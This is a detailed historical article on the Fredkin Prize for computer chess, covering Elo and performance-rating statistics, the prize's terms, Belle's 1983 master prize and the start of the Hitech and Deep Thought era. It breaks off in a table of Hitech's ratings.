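# The Fredkin Prize for computer chess, 1980 to 1997

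## How chess strength is measured

The computer scientist Edward Fredkin set up the Fredkin Prize for computer chess in 1980 with money from his foundation, which Carnegie Mellon University held in trust. It offered $5,000 to the first program to reach the rank of master (the master prize), $10,000 to the first to perform at grandmaster level (the intermediate prize), and $100,000 to the first to beat the world champion (the final prize). Belle won the master prize, Deep Thought won the intermediate prize, and Deep Blue won the final prize in 1997.

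It is harder to verify that a program plays at master or grandmaster level than that it has won a match against the world champion, because a chess score means little without knowing how strong the opponents were. Chess federations use ratings to account for this, and the first two prizes depended on ratings from the United States Chess Federation (USCF). The international federation, FIDE, keeps a separate rating list and awards the grandmaster title.

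### The Elo rule

Both federations use a system that Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chairman of the USCF's rating committee, began to design in 1959. The USCF adopted it in 1960 and FIDE in 1970. An Elo rating is a forecast. Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

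For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, so the expected score E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. The favourite should therefore score about 7.6 points over ten games. Winning 76 games and losing 24 counts the same in the formula as winning 52 and drawing 48, because both total 76 points.

The curve assumes that odds multiply, so if A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 9 to 1. Course notes from the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) derive the formula by taking logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition, so that only the difference between two ratings matters. On the chess scale, 400 points stand for odds of 10 to 1, and 200 points for the square root of that, 3.16 to 1. Odds of exactly 3 to 1 would take 191 points, which is why a 200-point lead gives 76% rather than 75%.

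In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978), Elo assumed that a player's performances follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200 points, which gives a different curve from the formula above. The USCF later switched to that formula. The two curves agree at a rating difference of 200 points and differ by about one percentage point in expected score at 400, so the choice matters mainly when the players' ratings are far apart.

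After each event, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that determines how much weight new results get relative to old ones. In Elo's day, the USCF used a K of 32, and FIDE used 10 for the top players on its list.

Elo checked the forecasts against 4,795 games from open tournaments in Milwaukee between 1961 and 1964. The lower-rated players were expected to score 1,256 points in total and scored 1,268, which is very good agreement. In one band, though, with rating gaps of 151 to 200 points, they took 30% of the points where the table predicted 27%. Larger samples have matched the forecasts less well. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) mentions an analysis of results from 2010 to 2014 that did not follow the official table, and FIDE compressed its ratings in March 2024 to bring results back in line with it.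 The curve is a fair working assumption for the USCF of the 1980s, but probably no more than that.

### Performance ratings

A rating blends years of results. To describe a single event, federations use a performance rating: the rating at which a player's expected score in those games would equal the actual score. If the opponents average Rc and the player takes a fraction p of the points, solving the Elo formula for d gives, to a good approximation,

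Rp = Rc + 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

The USCF also had a straight-line version that a tournament official could work out by hand:

Rp = Rc + 400 × (wins − losses) / games

Elo uses the example of Lajos Portisch, a Hungarian grandmaster who scored 10½ points from 15 games at Wijk aan Zee in 1975 against opponents averaging 2527. If each draw is counted as half a win and half a loss, Portisch had 10½ wins and 4½ losses. The straight-line formula gives 2527 + 400 × 6/15 = 2687, and the logarithmic one gives 2527 + 147 = 2674. Portisch's actual rating rose only from 2635 to about 2643, because FIDE's small K limited how much one tournament could change a rating.

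The two formulas diverge when scores are lopsided. A player who wins every game has no finite performance rating under the logarithmic formula, while the straight-line formula always puts that player 400 points above the opponents' average rating. Because the straight-line formula counts each win as the opponent's rating plus 400, beating a very weak opponent can lower the player's average. The choice of opponents can therefore affect a candidate's performance rating even when the candidate wins every game.

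Performance ratings can also place the loser of a match above the winner. In 1974 Anatoly Karpov, rated 2715, beat Viktor Korchnoi, rated 2645, by 12½ to 11½. Measured against each other's ratings, Karpov performed at 2659 and Korchnoi at 2701. Elo avoids this by measuring both from the average of their two ratings. When only one player has a rating, as when a new machine meets a human, the machine's performance is measured from the human's rating, and any error in that rating carries over to the machine's.

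### How uncertain a performance rating is

Chess results are noisy, and a performance rating inherits the noise. Its size follows from two quantities.

A player's score in a single game varies around the expected score. If the expected score is p and a share q of games end in draws, the variance is p(1 − p) − q/4. For evenly matched players who never draw, the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is half a point; draws reduce both. Averaging over N independent games divides the standard deviation by √N.

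The slope of the Elo curve then converts score into rating points. Differentiating the formula gives a slope of (ln 10/400) × p(1 − p). At an even score this is 0.00144 per rating point, so one percentage point of score is worth about seven rating points. Dividing the spread by the slope gives the approximate standard error:

SE ≈ √(p(1 − p) − q/4) / (0.00576 × p(1 − p) × √N)

With an even score and no draws this comes to 347/√N.

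| Games | Even score, no draws | Even score, one third drawn | 75% score, no draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 142 | 116 | 164 |
| 8 | 123 | 100 | 142 |
| 25 | 69 | 57 | 80 |
| 50 | 49 | 40 | 57 |
| 100 | 35 | 28 | 40 |

Halving the standard error of a rating takes four times as many games. A 95% range extends roughly two standard errors either way, so after 25 games it is still well over 200 points wide, more than a USCF class.

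Elo's table gives a slightly smaller error of 56.6 points for 25 games. He divides 283, the standard deviation of the difference between two players' performances, by √25. This treats each game as a direct measurement of how well both sides played, although only a win, draw or loss is recorded. His figure happens to match the result-based formula when about a third of the games are drawn, but it understates the error when there are fewer draws.

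Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the builders of Deep Thought, described the condition for the intermediate prize in the AIList Digest (1988), an electronic newsletter, as a performance above 2500 over 25 consecutive games. On the figures above, a program whose true strength is 2450 would clear 2500 in a given set of 25 games between one time in five and one time in four. Its odds improve if it keeps playing and may submit its best run. A performance far above 2500 is much less likely to be due to luck.

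The calculation also assumes that the opponents' ratings are right and that the player stays the same from game to game, and neither is quite true. Elo compared rating a player to locating a cork on choppy water with a metre stick waving in the wind. Machines are also hard to rate because their builders keep changing them. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, counts at most a dozen or so games against humans under standard tournament conditions for each major version of a machine. Games between computers do not help place a program on the human scale.

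### Ranks and titles

The USCF calls a player with a rating of 2200 a master and one with 2400 a senior master. It considers a rating provisional until the player has played about 25 games.

A player earns a FIDE title by producing exceptional results, known as norms, in tournaments that meet FIDE's conditions on length, foreign participation and the strength of the field. The 1986 edition of Elo's book sets out the rules at that time.

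| Rank or title | Federation | Main requirement in the mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Master | USCF | Rating of 2200 |
| Senior master | USCF | Rating of 2400 |
| International master | FIDE | Norms at a performance rating above 2450 over at least 24 games, and a rating of 2350 |
| Grandmaster | FIDE | Norms at a performance rating above 2600 over at least 24 games, and a rating of 2450 |

A player had to earn the norms within five years, though a few championships offered a faster way to a title. Players kept their titles for life.

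A rating estimates current strength and can fall, a performance rating describes one batch of games, and a title certifies that a person once met a set of conditions. The three can differ widely. Elo estimated that a player of 2500 strength who entered four tournaments a year would probably, through ordinary luck, produce the 2600 performances needed for a grandmaster title within five years. For the international master title, a player who entered one tournament a year needed a strength of about 2450, while a player who entered eight would probably earn it with a strength of 2370.

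"Grandmaster level" can refer to two different ratings. The 43 players who became grandmasters between 1978 and 1982 had an average rating of 2510, so 2500 is a reasonable mark for a typical new grandmaster. But FIDE required human candidates to perform at 2600 to earn the title. A program that performed at 2500 over 25 games had therefore matched the usual strength of new grandmasters but fallen short of the performance required for the title.

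### Two scales

A USCF rating of 2500 was not equivalent to a FIDE rating of 2500. The Elo rule fixes only the differences between players who compete in the same pool, so adding 100 points to every player's rating would not change any predicted result. The overall level of the ratings is a convention, and two federations can keep their ratings aligned only through players who appear on both lists.

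For FIDE's first list, Elo computed ratings for 208 international players from their games of 1966 to 1968, then used about a dozen who already had USCF ratings to align the two scales. After that, the two pools developed separately. The USCF rated everyone from novices to grandmasters. Juniors who improved quickly took points from established opponents, and USCF administrators added points to compensate. FIDE's pool included only players rated above 2200, most of them near their peak.

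By December 1988, according to Hsu's message in the AIList Digest, USCF ratings were about 70 to 100 points higher than FIDE ratings. He put Garry Kasparov, then world champion, at 2760 with FIDE and between 2830 and 2860 with the USCF. By that estimate, a USCF performance of 2500 corresponded to about 2400 to 2430 with FIDE, closer to the level of an international master than a grandmaster. Hsu was announcing his own team's claim to the prize, and a large gap weakened that claim, so there is little reason to suspect him of exaggerating the gap.

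The present-day conversion gives a similar result to Hsu's. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, multiply a FIDE rating above 2000 by 1.02 and add 20, which turns 2500 into 2570. This only weakly supports Hsu's figure, and his range is the better guide for the prize years, because both scales have changed since then. US Chess (2024), as the USCF now calls itself, reports that its ratings deflated from the mid-1990s to 2000, and it revised the conversion after FIDE compressed its ratings in 2024.

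### How the programs chose moves

A chess program of the period looked ahead through the legal moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, and scored the position at the end of each line. The score added up the values of the pieces (if a pawn counted as 100, a rook counted as around 500) and adjusted for factors such as mobility and king safety. The program then worked backwards, assuming that each side would pick its best move. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so the number of lines grows rapidly with depth. A shortcut called alpha-beta search abandons a line as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than an alternative already found. Even when the shortcut works well, Regan estimates that the search still grows about sixfold with each extra half-move. Speed therefore mattered a great deal, and several teams built special hardware to increase it. Ken Thompson, one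 of Belle's creators, played versions of the machine against each other at different search depths and found a gain of about 200 rating points per half-move, though a follow-up with his colleague Joe Condon found smaller gains beyond a depth of seven.

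## Fredkin sets up the prize, 1980

### The donor and the university

Edward Fredkin (1934–2023) was a wealthy programmer with no university degree. According to the Computer History Museum's *Edward Fredkin*, he left Caltech at 19 to join the US Air Force and became a fighter pilot. In 1956 the Air Force sent him to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where he learned to program. He later founded Information International, which at first read data from film into computers, and grew rich when the company went public. MIT made him a full professor in 1968, and he directed its computing laboratory, Project MAC, from 1971 to 1974.

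Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur who knew Fredkin for forty years, remembers him in *Programmer of the Universe* as a confident showman with many large ideas, among them a theory that the universe is a giant computation. Fredkin was also a friend of Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of artificial intelligence. In 1968, McCarthy was one of the computer scientists who bet the British chess player David Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978. Fredkin set up his prize in 1980 to encourage research on computer chess.

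Carnegie Mellon held the money, although Fredkin's academic career had been mostly at MIT. The most likely reason is that Hans Berliner, who administered the prize, was a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon. Berliner was a former world champion of correspondence chess, which is played by post. In July 1979, his backgammon program beat the champion Luigi Villa in Monte Carlo, according to a Pittsburgh Press article that Backgammon Galore reprinted as *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ*. However, the weaker player often wins a short backgammon match because the game uses dice.

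Fredkin also had a business tie to the university. By January 1982 he was running Three Rivers, a computer manufacturer that a Carnegie Mellon group had founded. But Wolfram recalls that Fredkin had only recently stepped in to rescue the firm, so the tie probably came too late to explain a choice made in 1980.

### Three stages, or one at first

Later accounts tend to date the whole three-stage award to 1980. The earliest wording of each stage suggests a more gradual start.

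The final prize was offered from the beginning. Berliner's report on the first Fredkin match, played in August 1980, gave the condition for winning it as beating the world champion "in official competition". In *Computers near supremacy across the chessboard*, a Washington Post story that also ran in Minneapolis, Nicholas Kristof (1982) mentioned only the $100,000 award and said the interest on it paid for "other prizes and competitions in computer chess". He also reported that the best programs were playing at master level or slightly below. He did not mention a separate $5,000 prize for reaching master, which would have been topical, though it could have been among the "other prizes".

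The master prize existed by 1983, the date of a photograph catalogued as the Computer History Museum's *Thompson and Condon receiving Fredkin prize* (1983). Its terms appear in *Fredkin Prize for Computer Math Discovery*, a January 1984 announcement of a second Fredkin prize, where Amarel (1984) noted the recent award of $5,000 for a master rating. The earliest wording for the intermediate prize is the 25-game condition in a December 1988 message from Hsu, whose team was about to collect the prize.

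Probably, then, Fredkin endowed the final prize in 1980 and the smaller awards followed as programs came within reach of them. The evidence is thin, since it rests partly on what a newspaper story left out, but this account is consistent with interest rates at the time. US Treasury bills paid more than 10% a year on average between 1980 and 1982, so $100,000 would have earned about $10,000 a year. Half a year's interest would have covered the master prize, and a full year's would have covered the intermediate prize, without touching the principal.

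### The programs in 1980

The leading program of the 1970s was CHESS, which Larry Atkin, David Slate and Keith Gorlen began at Northwestern University in 1968. It won eight of the ten North American computer championships from 1970 to 1979. Carnegie Mellon University (1977) reported in a press release that version 4.5, running on a Control Data supercomputer, had just won the Minnesota Open against human players of Class A and Expert rank (USCF ratings of 1800 to 2199).

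Later that year, CHESS 4.6 won the world computer title in Toronto. The crowd had hoped to see it play Kaissa, the defending champion from the Soviet Union. But Sports Illustrated's *lets go big beige machine* (1977) reported that Kaissa lost its opening game because of a bug its team had missed when reprogramming it a few weeks earlier. The pairings then kept the two programs apart, and CHESS played an early version of Belle in the last round.

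By 1980 version 4.9 was playing at about expert level, with a rating near 2000. ChessBase puts the programs of 1970 at roughly 1400, so the best of them had gained some 600 points in a decade. They were still about 200 points short of master, and much further from the world champion, Anatoly Karpov, whose FIDE rating was a little above 2700. The Elo formula gives a player rated 700 points below an opponent an expected score of about 1.7 points in a hundred games, and Elo's original curve gives less than one. Neither is reliable for so large a gap, but both suggest that no program of the day was close to winning the final prize.

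Thompson had entered versions of Belle in tournaments for several years, and one of them won the North American championship in 1978. In 1980 he and Condon had just finished a new machine with circuits built specially for chess, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *WCCC 1980*. It won the world computer championship in Linz, Austria, that September. The results table in the Game-AI Forum's *3rd World Computer Chess Championship* lists Belle and a program called Chaos level on 3½ points from four games, with Belle winning a playoff. CHESS 4.9 came fifth with 2½.

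A one-point difference over four games is weak evidence that Belle was the stronger program. The difference in hardware is more informative, since CHESS ran on a Cyber 176, one of the fastest general-purpose computers in the world, while Belle used a small DEC LSI-11 and custom chess circuits.

### The challenge matches

The first Fredkin challenge match took place at Stanford University on 18 and 19 August 1980, during the first national conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence and a month before the World Computer Chess Championship in Linz. CHESS 4.9 played a human with a similar rating. Berliner reported on the match in the October 1980 *SIGART Newsletter* (Volume 73) and in *AI Magazine*, Vol. 2 No. 2 (1981).

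An equal opponent was a sensible choice because a game between equals gives more information about a player's strength than a mismatch, whose result the ratings mostly predict. For the same reason, the standard error of a performance rating is smallest at an even score. Playing an equal human also gave a program serious practice against a person, at a time when programs often practiced against each other.

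The two-day match at Stanford was too short to show with much confidence which side of the line between expert and master CHESS 4.9 was on. At tournament time limits, two days leave room for two to four games. With an even score and no draws, the standard error of the rating estimate is about 245 points for two games and 174 for four. The gap between expert and master is only 200 points.

The matches were meant to keep programs and people playing each other while the final prize was unclaimed. Later Fredkin events could be larger. The Fredkin Masters Open of May 1988 had four computers in a field with more than 20 masters, according to *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (Berliner, 1989). In a tournament like that, each machine plays several people, so one opponent's poor form or inaccurate rating matters less.

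### What "official competition" left open

The 1980 condition named the opponent but specified little else. It did not fix the number of games, so either winning one game or winning a match could count as beating the champion in official competition, and these could differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose a program is rated 200 points below the champion and, ignoring draws, wins 24% of their games. Over six games, it has about an 81% chance of winning at least one but about a 3% chance of winning the match.

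It was also unclear whose approval made a competition official. FIDE controlled the world title, but the USCF rated programs in American tournaments. No champion had any duty to play. The phrase also did not specify whether a fast game or a regulation match would count, or whether the programmers could alter the machine between games.

Other descriptions of the prize were stricter. Kristof wrote of the first computer "that wins the world championship", and Amarel of a prize for a "world champion" system. Taken literally, Kristof's wording would have required FIDE to admit a program to its qualifying cycle, and the program would have had to get past a series of grandmasters before playing the champion. A program could beat the champion in an arranged match and still not meet that condition. Identifying the champion could also be awkward, since Karpov had received the title in 1975 without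 a game after Bobby Fischer refused to defend it.

None of this mattered much while the best program was 700 points behind. Berliner (1991) later set out the formal terms in *Rules for Awarding the Fredkin Prize for Chess*.

### A prize without a date

The Fredkin Prize supplied a resolution criterion, the stated condition that decides whether a forecast event has happened. It was not itself a forecast, because Fredkin gave no date or probability, so he would not have been wrong even if no machine had beaten the champion by 2050.

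The offer doesn't show when, or whether, Fredkin expected a machine to win, either. Someone who expected a win by 1985 could have put up $100,000 on these terms, as could someone who thought it would never happen and expected to keep the money. A long wait would also have made the prize less expensive in real terms. If the interest went to other competitions and the principal stayed at $100,000, inflation would have cut its purchasing power by about half by 1997. The sizes of the awards show that Fredkin and the university valued the last step far more than the first two, but they don't indicate how many years lay between them.

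Levy's bet was different because it had a deadline. In the 1977 press release from Carnegie Mellon University, when the bet had a little over a year to run, Berliner forecast that the computer side had a one in ten chance of winning. After Levy won, he offered to renew the bet for five years, but Kristof reported in August 1982 that no one had accepted. Levy's business partner, Kevin O'Connell, explained that Levy had not offered ten years because his own company's programs would soon be able to beat him.

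By then people close to the prize were also predicting when a computer would win the world championship. Berliner told Kristof that someone would certainly win the prize before the end of the century, and added, "my guess is about 1990". Robert Hyatt, whose program was then the Mississippi state champion, expected a computer to beat the world champion "probably within 20 years", or by 2002. The grandmaster Edmar Mednis thought it would never happen. He granted that programs were superb at looking several moves ahead, but argued that good chess depends on a feel for positions that no fixed rule can capture. He also argued that progress would get harder near the top, just as being able to run a mile in four minutes does not mean that a person can run it in two.

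Berliner's guess is close to a straight-line projection from the 1970s, when programs climbed from about 1400 to about 2000, or about 60 points a year. At that rate, they would have gained the remaining 700 points in just under 12 years and reached Karpov's level around 1992. Kristof did not report how Berliner arrived at his date, so the match may be a coincidence.

Calculating from search depth gives a later date. At Thompson's figure of 200 points per half-move, a program must search three and a half half-moves deeper to gain 700 points. If each extra half-move multiplies the work by six, the program needs a computer about 500 times faster, or nine doublings of speed. At one doubling every two years, that takes 18 years, until 1998. If the gains shrink with depth and each half-move adds only 100 points, it takes 36 years, until 2016.

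## Belle and the master prize, 1981 to 1983

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, built Belle with Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey. Belle's ratings allow a rough check of Thompson's estimate that each extra half-move of search added 200 rating points. *Computer Chess Timeline* (Wall, 2020) lists a New Jersey entry called "T. Belle", probably an early version that ran as ordinary software, with a USCF rating of 1464 in December 1978. By January 1982 the finished machine was rated 2168, a gain of 704 points.

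Speed alone could account for that. Wall puts the increase at 800-fold, from 200 positions a second to 160,000. If each extra half-move of depth multiplies the work by six, an 800-fold increase in speed adds about 3.7 half-moves, or some 750 points at Thompson's rate. The close agreement is partly luck, since nobody knows exactly which program earned the 1464 rating or over how many games.

Robert Hyatt, whose program Cray Blitz was Belle's main rival, years later put Belle's speed at about 1,000 positions a second in 1977, 5,000 in 1978 and 160,000 in 1980. He gave these figures in *Question about Program called Belle*, a thread on a computer chess forum. The earlier versions had special circuits to help with moves and scoring, while software ran the search. In the 1980 machine, circuits also handled the last six half-moves of a typical eight-half-move search. The machine used more than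 1,700 chips and cost about $20,000.

### From 2015 to 2203

According to Wall, the master prize was for the first computer with an "established" master's rating. That meant a non-provisional USCF rating of at least 2200. Hyatt recalls that it took 24 games to establish a rating. Wall cites the January 1983 issue of the USCF magazine *Chess Life* for the prize, so the offer was probably public months before Belle met its terms.

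Only rated tournament games counted, and Hyatt recalls that the USCF did not rate matches involving computers, so several of Belle's best-known appearances were irrelevant. In August 1981 Carl Storey, a 22-year-old master rated 2206, beat Belle in a two-game match in Vancouver and won $2,500 from the Fredkin Foundation. That October Belle played 33 people at once in New Jersey, winning 28 games and losing five. It came second in the U.S. Open speed championship in August 1982. A few months earlier, US Customs had seized it on its way to an event in Moscow and kept it for over a month.

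Wall gives these ratings from USCF lists:

| List | Belle | Cray Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| January 1981 | 2015 | 1690 (as Blitz, on an earlier computer) |
| January 1982 | 2168 | 2258 (provisional, 5 games) |
| April 1983 | 2119 | 2123 |
| October 1983 | 2203 | not given |

In January 1981 Belle was the world computer champion, but its rating was still below the 2074 rating of CHESS 4.6, an older version of the program Belle had replaced as champion.

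Few details of the rated games survive. The online database entry *Belle (Computer)* lists twelve games, none of them a rated game against a human. The best-documented rated game is a loss. On 21 February 1983, at the U.S. Amateur Team Championship, Belle played third board for Bell Laboratories against Dana Mackenzie, a Princeton mathematics student who had been rated 1989 at the end of 1982. Belle lost a rook for a bishop in the middlegame. Later it used its remaining bishop to protect an advanced pawn, and its evaluation improved from about two and a half pawns behind to three quarters of a pawn behind. Mackenzie saw that the bishop could no longer stop a passed pawn on the far side of the board. Belle's evaluation missed this because the pawn needed more moves to promote than Belle could search, a failure programmers call the horizon effect.

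If Belle was still rated 2168, its expected score in that game was 0.74, and with a K-factor of 32 the defeat lowered its rating by about 24 points. It needed very good results to be over 2200 by the autumn. Levy (1984) wrote in *The intelligent gamer* that Belle and Cray Blitz had both beaten players rated above 2300 in tournaments, but he did not name the opponents or the events.

The U.S. Open of August 1983 probably raised Belle's rating to master level. Wall reports a score of 8½ points from 12 games and a performance rating of 2363, but cites no source, and Levy does not mention the result. The score is unconfirmed, but the rating lists allow a partial check. Under the USCF's straight-line formula, a margin of five points over 12 games adds 167 to the opponents' average rating, so a performance of 2363 implies opponents averaging about 2196. At a rating of 2119, Belle would have been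 expected to score 4.7 points against them. It scored 3.8 points more than that, which at a K of 32 would have raised its rating to 2241.

That is 38 points above the published 2203. But for some years the USCF used a K of 24 for players rated from 2100 to 2399, which gives a new rating of 2210, only 7 points too high. A few other games between April and October could explain the remaining difference. The reported result is therefore plausible, but other combinations of results would have produced the same rating.

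### Why the accounts give different years

A 1997 report in AI Magazine dates Belle's master rank to 1981, while a Computer History Museum caption, *Valvo, Mittman, Newborn and Thompson at the 13th North American Computer Chess* (1982), gives 1982. Levy and Wall both give 1983, which evidence from the time favours. In November 1983 the computer scientist Tony Marsland, who had competed in the world computer championship the month before, reported in *Albertan Ties for Second in World Championship!?* that the USCF had recognised Belle at the championship as the first program with a master rating and presented a certificate (Marsland, 1983). Belle's ratings of 2168 in January 1982 and 2119 in April 1983 also count against an earlier date.

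Levy dates the 2203 rating to September 1983 and Wall dates it to October, probably because ratings were published some time after they were calculated. Belle received its certificate at the championship, which ran from 22 to 25 October. The $5,000 from the Fredkin Foundation was a separate award, still recent when Amarel wrote in January 1984. If the museum is right to date its photograph of the presentation to 1983, Thompson and Condon received the money in the last weeks of that year.

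The 1981 date may come from an achievement by Cray Blitz. That year the program won all five of its games at the Mississippi State Championship, including one against Joe Sentef, a master rated 2262. In the same forum thread, Evans posted a chronology that credited Cray Blitz with the first master rating, and Hyatt corrected him. The USCF had listed the rating as "2258/5", meaning 2258 after five games, and Cray Blitz never played enough rated games to establish a master rating. Hyatt, Gower and Nelson (1988) likewise wrote only of "master level performance ratings" in their book chapter *Cray Blitz*.

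Five wins were weak evidence of master strength. Under the straight-line formula, a perfect score and a performance of 2258 imply opponents averaging 1858. The four opponents other than Sentef averaged only about 1757, more than 400 points below master. Sentef lost after moving his king into a short combination that cost him a piece. By April 1983 Cray Blitz's rating had fallen to 2123. The requirement for an established rating had kept a program from winning the prize on the basis of one good weekend.

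The 1982 date is harder to dismiss because Mackenzie also remembers Belle as having just become a master before their game in February 1983. Ratings change between lists, so Belle might have reached 2200 during 1982 and fallen below it by April. But Mackenzie was writing more than 35 years later, when Belle's place in history was well known, and if Belle had reached 2200 with an established rating in 1982, it should have received the certificate and the prize a year sooner. Both the caption and the recollection are most likely a year early.

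### 2203 or 2250

A retrospective on Cray Blitz from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives Belle's rating as 2250, but 2203 has much better support. Levy had published that figure by November 1984, and in *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master*, Berliner (1988) called 2203 the "high water mark" that Belle had set for computers. Hyatt first remembered 2208, then accepted 2203 when another contributor to the thread gave that number.

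Berliner also wrote that his own machine, Hitech, broke the computer record in October 1985 with a rating of 2233, which would not have been a record if Belle had reached 2250. He had some reason to prefer a lower figure for Belle, but as administrator of the prize he also had good reason to know Belle's rating.

The 2250 figure may be Cray Blitz's rating. Hyatt remembers the program being rated 2250 at the October 1983 championship, about five games short of an established rating, and a history of Cray Blitz could easily have mixed up the two numbers. But his memory fits poorly with the April rating of 2123, and he may have been thinking of the provisional 2258. Belle is unlikely to have peaked later, because Thompson largely stopped entering it in tournaments after 1983.

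### What one crossing of 2200 measured

Belle's rating was three points above the 2200 required for master. With a K-factor of either 24 or 32, scoring half a point less in a recent game would have left it below 2200.

A player's published rating wanders even when the player's strength stays the same. Each result pushes it up or down, and the Elo rule gradually pulls it back towards the true value. For a long series of games against equal opponents, the standard deviation of this wandering is approximately

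√(K × v / 2b)

where v is the variance of a single result (0.25 without draws) and b is the slope of the Elo curve at an even score (0.00144 per point). This gives 46 points for a K of 24 and 53 for a K of 32. One of the forum contributors put the error in a USCF rating at about 50 points either way, which is much the same.

A rating of 2203 by itself made it only slightly more likely than not that Belle's true strength was above 2200. Belle's ratings on the last three lists average 2163, and the search hardware was the same throughout. A machine with a constant strength of 2160 would show a rating of 2200 or more about a fifth of the time. The U.S. Open result suggests that Belle was stronger than this, if Wall's figures are right, but a performance rating based on that score over 12 games has a standard error of about 110 points before allowing for draws. Belle was probably a borderline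 master, with a true strength between 2150 and 2250.

The prize did not require a program to maintain its rating. The USCF had a stricter standard in its life master title, which has traditionally required 300 games with a rating above 2200. Hyatt calls Belle's award a "life master certificate", but he describes the requirement for an ordinary master, a rating of 2200 after at least 24 games. Thompson had little reason to risk the rating once he had it, and Mackenzie suspects that reaching it completed the experiment for him. A program that stops playing when it crosses a threshold is more likely than not to stop when its rating is temporarily high, so its final rating tends to overstate its strength. A second set of 25 games would have reduced this bias with little extra effort.

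The rating also depended on how people played against machines. In December 1982, according to Wall, *New Scientist* described computer chess as clumsy and ugly, and attributed the machines' wins mainly to human miscalculation. Exploiting mistakes is a chess skill that a rating should reward, but opponents might have made more mistakes against a machine than against a person of the same rating, because they didn't take the machine seriously or didn't know its strengths.

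Berliner saw this with Hitech a few years later, and attributed much of its early rise to opponents who played carelessly and threw away winning positions. By 1988 about 80% of those willing to play it seemed well prepared, and some had collected its games to study. Belle earned its rating before such preparation was common, so its 2203 rating may have somewhat overstated its strength. Levy, who had been playing against programs for years, beat Cray Blitz 4–0 in April 1984, six months after it became world computer champion. Four games are too few to prove much, but the score is consistent with experience against machines helping human players.

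An opponent's inexperience with computers did not always help Belle. Mackenzie had never played one and won partly by letting Belle damage White's pawn structure, believing that its programmers would overvalue such damage. Players could also usually decline to face a computer. A commenter on the database entry *Cray Blitz (Computer)* recalls that the 1981 Mississippi title went to an expert who had refused to play the program. If the players who declined were mostly those with a poor feel for machine play, Belle's opponents were tougher for it than their ratings suggested. Nobody seems to have recorded who turned Belle down, so there is no way to estimate the size of this effect.

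### Expectations, and Belle's later games

In 1976 the psychologist Eliot Hearst, a senior master, wrote that a program could beat a master only if the master blundered, "perhaps in a drunken stupor while playing 50 games simultaneously". Sentef did blunder against Cray Blitz in 1981, but in an ordinary tournament game. By 1984 both Cray Blitz and Belle had beaten players rated above 2300. Berliner had become more optimistic well before Belle's award. In 1980 he gave a computer an even chance of beating the world champion by 1990, and in 1981 he expected it to happen by then, "and maybe a lot sooner".

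Forecasters still disagreed widely about when a computer would become world champion at the North American computer championship in October 1982. Monroe Newborn, a computer scientist who helped run these events, expected one within five years. Dan and Kathe Spracklen, who wrote the microcomputer program Sargon, said 15 years. The most common guess was around 2000. Thompson, whose machine would win the master prize a year later, said more than 20 years, which was longer than almost anyone else who gave a date.

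There is little sign that the award changed these estimates. Levy wrote in 1984 that Belle was a "far cry" from Bobby Fischer, but that someone who was not a chess professional could not tell the difference. He predicted that a program would beat a grandmaster in a tournament game by 1994. In *Chess on Chips*, a magazine article from about the same time, he expected a microcomputer to be able to beat Belle within five to eight years. Now that a program had reached master rank under the same rules as a human, the next targets were grandmasters and the world champion.

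Belle lost its world computer title at the championship where it received the certificate. It finished sixth of 22 with three points from five games, according to the table in Game AI Forum's *4th World Computer Chess Championship*. Its two losses were to Cray Blitz, which won the event, and Nuchess, both running on Cray supercomputers. Marsland reported that both had searched more deeply than Belle. Cray Blitz did so despite examining only about 20,000 positions a second by Hyatt's estimate, an eighth of Belle's rate. Hyatt says that better move ordering let his program search one half-move deeper. Alpha-beta search saves the most work when it tries the best moves first, and Belle's circuits could sort only the captures.

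Belle was stronger than its sixth place suggested. Its opponents scored a total of 17 points, more than any other entrant's opponents did. Belle had three points from four games before the last round and would have shared first place by beating Cray Blitz, but it lost. Hyatt remembers David Welch presenting the master certificate to Thompson after that game.

Belle played in the North American computer championship in 1984, missed it in 1985 and won it in 1986. Several teams were absent in 1986 because they had already travelled to the world championship in Germany. Belle entered again in 1990 and lost to Deep Thought in 60 moves.

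## Hitech, Deep Thought and the intermediate prize, 1984 to 1989

To win the intermediate prize, a program needed a USCF performance rating of at least 2500 over 25 consecutive games in tournaments against humans. The two main candidates were both at Carnegie Mellon. Berliner, who administered the prize, led the Hitech team, and a group of graduate students built Deep Thought. Deep Thought met the condition in November 1988 with a performance of about 2660.

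### The 25-game rule

Nobody seems to have recorded who chose these terms, or when. Hsu wrote to the AIList Digest on 17 December 1988 that Deep Thought had "now met all the requirements", so someone had settled them before he claimed the money. Berliner, who ran the prize and later published its formal rules, is the most likely author.

Both federations already used roughly 25 games as a minimum, and 2500 was the usual rating of a new grandmaster, although on FIDE's scale, not the USCF's.

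According to the Chessprogramming wiki's summary of Berliner's report on the award, the prize required 25 "contiguous games in human tournaments". This rule excluded championships between computers and, read literally, arranged matches against a single person. A team could choose which game started the run, but it could not combine its best results from different months.

Belle had needed an established rating, which included its older results. A test based only on the latest 25 games suited a machine that was improving quickly, but its result was noisier.

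### Hitech

Carl Ebeling designed Hitech's hardware for his doctoral thesis, using 64 chips to generate moves, one for each square of the board. Berliner supplied most of its chess knowledge as patterns that the machine could recognise on the board. Hitech examined about 120,000 positions a second, somewhat fewer than Belle, so its higher rating did not come from greater speed.

| Date | Hitech's USCF rating |
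|---|---|
| 1985, first events | 2150 |
| October 1985 | 2233 |
| December 1985 | 2301 |
| July 1986 | 2359 |
| July 1988 | 2405 |
| September 1988 | 2407 |
| May 1990 | 2413 |

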